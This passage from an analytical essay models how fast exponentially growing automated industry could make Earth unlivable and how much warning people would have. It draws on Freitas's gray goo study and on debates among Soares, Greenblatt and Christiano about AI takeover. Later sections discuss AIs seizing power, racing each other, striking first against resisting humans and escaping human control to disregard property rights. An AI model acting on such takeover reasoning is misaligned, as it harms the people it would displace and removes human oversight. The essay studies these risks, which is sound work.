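| 2 | 2.8 years | 3 months |
| 1 | 1.9 years | 3 weeks |

Learning at an ordinary pace shortens the warning by a third or less. In the fastest case, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, the expansion looks like this:

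| Share of land taken | Time since the notice point | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 23 months |
| 2% | 12 months | 11 months |
| 4% | 18 months | 5 months |
| 8% | 21 months | 10 weeks |
| 16% | 22½ months | 3½ weeks |
| 32% | 23¼ months | 2 days |

The warning time for a given expansion depends on when it is measured. People would have almost two years at the notice point but less than a month at 16%.

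Anyone who extrapolated from recent growth would also overestimate the time left, because growth would be accelerating. After 18 months, industry would occupy 4% of the land, and its latest doubling would have taken six months. If later doublings also took six months, 19 months would remain, but they would be faster, leaving only five months.

When growth speeds up this much, watching for early signs also adds far more warning time than making society a little hardier. If people noticed one doubling earlier, at 0.5%, they would gain two years, because the doubling before the notice point takes twice as long as the one after it. If they could survive until industry had 70% of the land instead of 35%, they would gain ten days.

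### How far the speed-up could go

Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate from the fewer than 100,000 humanoids that companies had made by 2025 to the number of robots that Earth could power, and the warning time depends heavily on that starting point. If a tenth of the industry's 52 TW at the notice point went to robots that use 100 watts each, there would be about 50 billion robots, which is 19 doublings above 100,000. Even if the growth rate doubled only once every five doublings, the number of robots would already be doubling in under a month, and the warning would be about 15 weeks.

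People have been building steel mills, mines and machine-tool plants for generations, so experience has much less left to teach them about building these faster. Industry as a whole would double only once or twice between now and the notice point, which would add too little experience to speed up its growth much. Robots are a small part of the equipment that a growing economy needs, so these older industries would probably limit how fast the economy grows. That favours the table that starts from a one-year doubling and gives three to four years of warning, unless AI finds entirely new ways to do what those industries do.

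Energy also limits the speed-up. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* calculates that even if every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy to make, a solar farm with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line would need almost four days to double, not counting the factories that build it. With today's best methods and the factories included, it would need 16 days. The three-week doubling at the end of the fastest case is therefore close to the limit set by the power supply, and it would require factories that robots could build in a few weeks.

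Learning requires time as well as production experience. If machines are redesigned every three weeks, no design can be observed through a year of wear before the next one replaces it. Past learning curves come from industries that grew slowly enough for long-term problems to show up, so they may overestimate how fast an industry that doubles in weeks would improve. If superintelligent AI needed fewer experiments than people do, the curves could instead underestimate the rate of improvement.

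### Machines that eat the biosphere

The closest published precedent for this calculation is Freitas's study of microscopic machines that use living things as raw material and fuel. He asked how quickly they could consume the whole biosphere and whether anyone would notice in time.

Freitas gets his main result by dividing the heat the machines would release by the rate at which Earth could shed it. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, converting them into machines would release 5 × 10²³ joules. In his model, a planet that is 4 °C warmer radiates about 10,000 TW more to space. Shedding the heat at that rate would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, which he rounds to 20. He chose 4 °C because he thought climate scientists would detect that much warming immediately. Machines that worked faster would heat the planet more and so be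 detected sooner.

The model leaves out the greenhouse effect, which would increase the warming, and the oceans, which would delay it. The two omissions roughly cancel. In the one-box model used earlier for nuclear heat, 10,000 TW for 19 months also warms Earth by about 4 °C.

Freitas estimates that machines that let the planet reach an average of 27 °C would consume the biosphere in about seven months. He gets this total by taking the four months needed for the last doubling and multiplying by two to allow for the earlier doublings. But the four months already cover the heat from consuming the entire biosphere, so the total should be closer to four months. On either estimate, heat would start to slow the machines when they had consumed only 0.001% of the biosphere and had 17 doublings left.

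Unlike an accelerating industry, machines limited by heat consume the same mass each day. So if people could not survive the loss of 35% of the biosphere, they would have about a third of Freitas's times, or nearly seven months in the slow case and five to ten weeks in the fast one.

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply to the study, Finney (2000) argued that the 20-month case makes no sense. The machines would need to go that slowly only to stay hidden, and people would notice the loss of New York without measuring a rise in temperature. Finney also thought 100 megajoules per kilogram was too high, since plants use 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they take in. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would fall to about three weeks.

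McCluskey (2000) pointed out in another reply, *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, that the machines could kill living things without fully converting them. They might turn a tenth of what they ate into copies of themselves and store the rest in a "stomach". Destruction could then spread about ten times faster for the same amount of heat. Both objections are sound, so Freitas's 20 months is better read as one case among many than as a prediction.

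Freitas's solar-powered airborne machines would give even less warning. They would double in number about every half hour and eventually block out the sun. Instruments in 2000 could detect a 1% dimming, which would come 3.5 hours before complete darkness. Detectors a million times more sensitive, like the dust monitors in chip factories, would increase the warning time to only about 14 hours.

Those hours apply if somebody releases the machines everywhere at once. From a single site, at an average wind speed of 10 metres per second, the machines would take about a month to spread around the world. With 10,000 evenly spaced sites, it would take six hours.

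Ordinary economic growth is unlikely to produce free-roaming replicators. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) uses Freitas's limits to study what astronomers would see if such machines destroyed life on a planet. It reports that free-roaming replicators are probably not the most efficient design for manufacturing. A central computer that directs production would be safer and cheaper. Someone would have to build free-roaming machines on purpose, as Freitas also thought, so his times apply to a different scenario from the solar farms and factories in the first table.

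### From noticing to acting

Warning time is useful only if people can do something with it. They have to agree on what is happening, decide to stop it and then actually stop it, and industry keeps growing in the meantime. The latest point at which they can begin is

latest level = unlivable level / 2^(response time / doubling time)

Suppose the whole response takes six months and Earth becomes unlivable when industry covers 35% of the land. If industry doubles once a year, people must begin responding before it covers 25%, which leaves them more than four years after the notice point to decide. If it doubles every six months, they must begin before it covers 18%. If it doubles every 16 days, they must begin by the time it covers 0.013%, an area about the size of Kuwait. Industry reaches that size more than six doublings before the notice point.

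The result also depends on how long governments take to respond. If they take two years and industry doubles every year, they would have to begin before the 9% mark, which comes about three years after the notice point.

Stored grain would feed people for some months after the fields were gone. That would add little to a warning of five years, but it could double a warning of 12 weeks. The extra months would help only if people could use them to take back farmland or make food in factories.

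Freitas was optimistic about acting in time. Against the airborne machines, he proposed keeping 88 kilograms of defensive robots ready at each of a million sites, where they could unfold a net around the planet and filter the machines out of the air. One sweep would take about 24 hours, but the sky would go dark 3.5 hours after dimming by 1%. He expected the robots to catch up afterwards, because the machines would no longer be growing exponentially and would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

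To protect living things on the ground, he suggested about 10²¹ robots that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Finney objected that such a system would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that the biosphere could be destroyed ten times over before anyone had built it. McCluskey added that people had often had early warning of AIDS, wildfires and invasions and still suffered badly.

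The objection also applies to industry that doubles in weeks. If industry doubled every 16 days, a two-year response would have to begin when it covered less than one square metre, so in practice governments would need to have the power to shut it down before it started running.

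## Whether expansion would run at full speed to that point

The last step of the procedure is to ask whether growth would continue until people could no longer live on Earth. Every warning time above depends on this. If industry stopped at 10% of the land and left the farms alone, most people would survive and Earth would remain livable, so the warning times would not apply.

Whether growth stops early depends largely on who controls the industry. Nearly all people want to survive, so if people are in control, the danger is that they can't agree to stop or can't enforce an agreement. If AI systems have taken control, growth stops early only if they have some reason to stop it.

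### Growth without any wish to kill

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them if it had a use for the land, energy and materials they depend on. Some readers suggest that it might leave Earth alone and mine asteroids. Soares answers that it would use both, as long as each yielded more energy than it took to collect.

He recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning the living things on a square metre releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That is about right. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on land, and burning it all would release about 140 megajoules per square metre of land, or eight days of sunlight in a sunny place. A square metre of Binder's solar film would deliver nine times that much energy in a year, so industry would gain much more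 by covering forested land with film than by burning the trees.

In the story by Critch and Tsimerman, markets and elections lead to the same result. Robots gain legal rights, join the workforce and eventually outnumber people as consumers and voters. When solar panels then start to replace crops, the people who protest don't have the money or votes to stop it. The dates look too early, since the story has humanoid robots common in cities from 2027 and companies still make far too few for that. The order of events matters more than the dates, and in the story people lose their political power before they lose their farmland.

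To keep their fields, people would have to pay as much as the land could earn from solar power. The world has 0.19 hectares of cropland per person, and solar film on that area would deliver about 76 kilowatts in a sunny place. If electricity sold for one cent per kilowatt-hour, that power would be worth about \$6,700 a year, before subtracting the cost of the film. Billions of people could not pay that much. At a tenth of a cent, which is possible in a world with so much power, the amount falls to \$670.

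Food made from electricity would be far cheaper. Feeding one person for a year would take about \$88 worth of electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, plus the cost of the factory. Mass starvation would therefore happen only if people had almost no income or nobody built the factories. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives a reason to expect both. Competition from AI could make even necessities unaffordable, and markets might stop producing for people if their share of spending kept shrinking.

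Countries and companies might keep expanding even if they saw the danger, because holding back would leave them behind. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and military power depends on production. He expects regulation to slow the build-up but not stop it, because someone would always allow the robots. If one American state bans them, the factories will move to a neighboring state. If the United States and China both ban them, any other country can still become very rich by allowing them.

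Restraint by most countries would still delay expansion. Suppose countries with 90% of the automated industry stop expanding and the other 10% keeps growing. To cover as much land as the whole industry would have, that 10% needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, extra doublings. This takes more than three years if industry doubles once a year, but less than eight weeks if it doubles every 16 days.

### How little it would cost to keep people alive

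Even AIs that had seized effectively all power, against their developers' intentions, might not let everyone die, because keeping people alive would delay their expansion only slightly. Ryan Greenblatt makes this argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Distant galaxies will stay within reach for billions of years, so the AIs would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. Very slight concern for people could be enough to make them accept the delay.

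Greenblatt doesn't derive the month, but a rough calculation supports it. Giving eight billion people today's average energy use, plus food made from electricity, would take about 28 TW. An industry that covered 35% of the land would produce about 1,800 TW, so it would have to set aside 1.5% of its output. If equipment is needed in the same proportion as energy, then

delay = doubling time × log₂ (1 / (1 − share set aside))

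This comes to eight days if industry doubles once a year, and about five hours if it doubles every ten days.

People would then live in shelters or sealed cities, with machines on the land outside. Greenblatt warns that AIs slightly concerned about people might house them this way while destroying the biosphere. Preserving Earth would hold industry back more than sheltering people would. An industry that left all cropland and pasture alone would have only 63% of the land. Giving up the rest would set it back two-thirds of a doubling, or eight months at one doubling a year. If industry can keep growing at sea or in space, it is only delayed. Otherwise, it permanently loses more than a third of its potential power.

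Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar estimate in a comment on Soares's post. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow the AIs by "more like a month than a year". He also thinks people would gladly spend a trillionth of their resources, about \$100 a year for all of humanity, on many things they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well. He would therefore be surprised if AIs had no preference about the civilisation that built them.

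Soares replies that the post concerns only AIs that don't care about people at all, and that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. An AI that cared about something vaguely like people might also replace them with whatever satisfied that preference better. The two therefore agree about what an indifferent AI would do but disagree about how likely an AI is to be indifferent. Nobody has an experiment that could settle this for AIs far more capable than people.

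Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that this motive would be too weak at 20%, then lowers it to 15% because some AIs might care much more. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives about a 72% chance that people are protected and a 28% chance that they are not. He lowers the 28% slightly because AIs might not want to expand quickly.

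He estimates that if AI takes over, there is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. When he adds deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to kill, the chance of extinction rises to 25%, and about half of all people die on average.

Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort, and the result depends heavily on the first number, the chance of even slight concern. One reader replied that this was no more than 10 to 15%. With that figure and the rest of Greenblatt's method unchanged, the chance that expansion kills a large share of people is around 90%.

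AIs that start out concerned for people might also lose that concern as they multiply. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AIs stay aligned, or keep serving human interests, only through continued human effort. As the number of AIs grows, each receives less of that effort, and alignment eventually disappears. If the AIs can also outgrow people without human help, the human population falls to zero. The same can happen if people leave AIs to guide one another. Under the model's assumptions, growth alone could be enough to end alignment, but the model doesn't establish that real AIs need continued human effort to stay aligned. If they do, ten doublings of the AI population would leave each AI with about a thousandth of the effort.

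### What a 30-day delay costs in a race

Greenblatt lists exceptions in which an AI's slight concern for people would not save them. An AI might be impatient, so that a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of what it values. Several AIs might be racing to expand and unable to coordinate. Or an AI might never get around to helping, just as human organisations rarely act on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work.

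Slight impatience would be enough. An AI that valued next year's resources 0.001% less than this year's would lose about a millionth of their value by waiting a month, whereas human investors typically discount the future by several percent a year. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they would gain less from it and be more willing to accept deals from people.

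A race makes even patient AIs behave as if they were impatient. Suppose two AIs control industries of equal size, and one pauses for 30 days to protect people while the other keeps growing. If industry doubles once a year, the rival ends up only 6% larger. If industry doubles every ten days, the rival doubles three times during the pause and ends up eight times as large. The table gives the share of their combined industry that the AI has left after pausing:

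| Doubling time | Rival's relative size after 30 days | Share left after a 30-day pause | Share left after a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.03 times | 49% | 41% |
| 1 year | 1.06 times | 49% | 33% |
| 6 months | 1.12 times | 47% | 20% |
| 16 days | 3.7 times | 21% | Almost nothing |
| 10 days | 8 times | 11% | Almost nothing |
| 3 days | About 1,000 times | 0.1% | Almost nothing |

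The table assumes that protecting people takes 30 days however fast industry grows, while the shelter calculation used a delay that shrank along with the doubling time. Which assumption is better depends on whether building shelters or moving people into them takes longer. Robots that double every ten days could build shelters very quickly, but people would not move into them any faster. The world's airlines carry about 5 billion passengers a year, so moving everyone at that rate would take 19 months. Building the shelters where people already live would avoid most of this travel, though people would still have to agree to go in.

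If industry doubled yearly, a competitor could spend a month protecting people without losing much relative power. If it doubled every ten days, the competitor might lose most of its relative power in that month, which is why Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could win quickly. That would remove the pressure to race, but everyone's survival would depend on that AI's preferences.

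The loss also matters more if it is permanent. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether a country with 60% of the world's output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources, and leaves the question open. Even a 6% disadvantage might seem too dangerous to accept if a small lead turns into lasting control, but a short pause sets a country back much less if latecomers can still claim their share.

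### Law and the ownership of land

Governments can act quickly when they already have the powers they need. Days after Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5, the US government put temporary export controls on it, as Binder mentions. In spring 2020, governments told about half the world's people to stay at home within a month of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic. New international law takes much longer. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, but the Montreal Protocol, which restricts the chemicals responsible, did not take effect until January 1989.

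If industry doubled once a year, a treaty that took four years would have to be under way by the time industry covered 2.2% of the land, about 14 months after the notice point. If industry doubled every six months, governments would have to start almost a year and a half before the notice point. A month-long emergency response could wait until industry covered 33% of the land if it doubled yearly. With 16-day doublings, the response would have to begin by 9.5%, which is seven weeks after the notice point. It would work only if governments could physically switch the machines off.

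Governments might not want to slow the expansion. In a scenario from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), countries offer tax incentives to automated companies, which bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. Binder compares a fully automated country to a petrostate, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because their money comes from oil. If people no longer supplied taxes or soldiers, governments would have less reason to protect those people's land.

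Permits and inspections could slow the build-up without any such decision. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a sceptic expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid robot to 100 million or a billion of them, because factories and regulatory approval take time. That is not especially slow growth. If the first batch were 1,000 robots, reaching 100 million would take 16.6 doublings of between 7 and 14 months each, about the same as in Binder's estimates for the whole economy. Delays of this kind would mostly come before the notice point.

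Land ownership could limit the expansion immediately, because the rules already exist. Farmers can refuse to sell, and countries can refuse to let foreign industry in. The United States and China together have about 14% of the world's land. Industry confined to those two countries would fill them 3.8 doublings after the notice point and never reach 35% of the world's land, though the world would lose both countries' harvests.

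But each farmer who sells barely reduces the food supply, so many might sell before rising food prices made the danger clear. Governments also take land from unwilling owners for roads and dams, and could do so for solar farms. Legal title would give little protection against AIs that had escaped human control. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that two economies on one planet might come into conflict over land, energy and minerals, and that a sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights and capture all physical capital.

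### Resistance

People would probably resist before Earth became unlivable. In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin considers it unlikely that industrial growth would kill people passively. He expects that people facing the prospect of boiling oceans would resist desperately, and would either defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or provoke it into exterminating them. If Levin is right, a war would shorten the warning time regardless of who won.

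Armed resistance would have to start early. Automated industry would overtake today's entire economy when it covered only 0.4% of the land, well before the notice point. Converting car plants to make weapons would take a few years, and an industry that doubled every year would grow several-fold in that time. People would therefore have to fight mainly with the weapons they already had. Solar farms and long power lines would be easy targets, at least until robots guarded them.

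The threat of resistance also gives an AI a reason to strike first. Soares argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them might be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent it. A commenter disagrees, because even several superintelligent AI guards for each person would use only a small share of the AIs' total resources. An AI that was already secure could easily spare those resources. Human resistance would be most likely to succeed while the AI was still weak, but that is also when it would be most likely to lead to mass killing.

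### Agreements among AIs

Racing AIs could agree to slow down together or to leave farmland alone. If all of them pause, nobody's share changes, and each loses only a little time. The difficulty is cheating. A competitor that expands secretly between two inspections multiplies its industry by

2^(time between inspections / doubling time)

To keep that gain below 10%, inspectors would have to visit every 50 days if industry doubled once a year, and every 33 hours if it doubled every ten days. AIs might negotiate within hours, but the sensors and access rights would have to be in place before the race began, because setting them up could take longer than the warning time once industry was doubling in days.

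An agreement might also leave people out. In the comments on Soares's post, one participant suggests that AIs could agree on how to divide up the biosphere and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Another compares AIs to the colonial powers, which constantly fought one another while they conquered other peoples. Others doubt that AIs would find it easier to coordinate than people do. People would be safest with an agreement they had helped to write while the AIs still needed human factories, land or consent.

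### Moving industry into space

Industry could also keep growing in space, where nobody lives and sunlight is about seven times as strong as the day-and-night average in a sunny place on the ground. The obstacle is launching the first machinery. A very large rocket burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane to put 100 tonnes into orbit, and landing 100 tonnes on the Moon would take about ten such flights, most of them carrying fuel. Landing machinery there would therefore take roughly 5 gigajoules per kilogram, about 50 times the energy needed to make it.

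If industry stopped expanding on Earth at the notice point and put a tenth of its 52 TW into launches for a year, it could land about 33 million tonnes of machinery. That would take 9,000 launches a day, compared with roughly 300 worldwide in all of 2025. With as much power per kilogram as NASA's lunar factory, the new industry would start with two-thirds of a terawatt and need 6.3 doublings to reach 52 TW. At one doubling a year, the move would set growth back by about seven years, or about five if half the power went into launches.

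A single patient AI might accept that, because a few years hardly matter over billions of years. A competitor probably wouldn't, since a rival that stayed on Earth for those five years would become 32 times as large and cover about a third of the land. If industry on Earth kept doubling as fast as industry in space, industry on the Moon would never catch up. Expansion into space protects people only if something else, such as a law or an agreement, stops the expansion on Earth, and that decision would have to come within the ordinary warning time.

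Growth in space would eventually reach a limit too. Starting from today's 20 TW, industry could double about 44 times before it used the sun's entire output, which would take about 44 years at one doubling a year. Collectors around the sun would then leave Earth dark and frozen unless their builders left a gap for its light. According to Forethought, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so the gap would barely reduce the collectors' power. Soares still expects that an indifferent AI would leave none.
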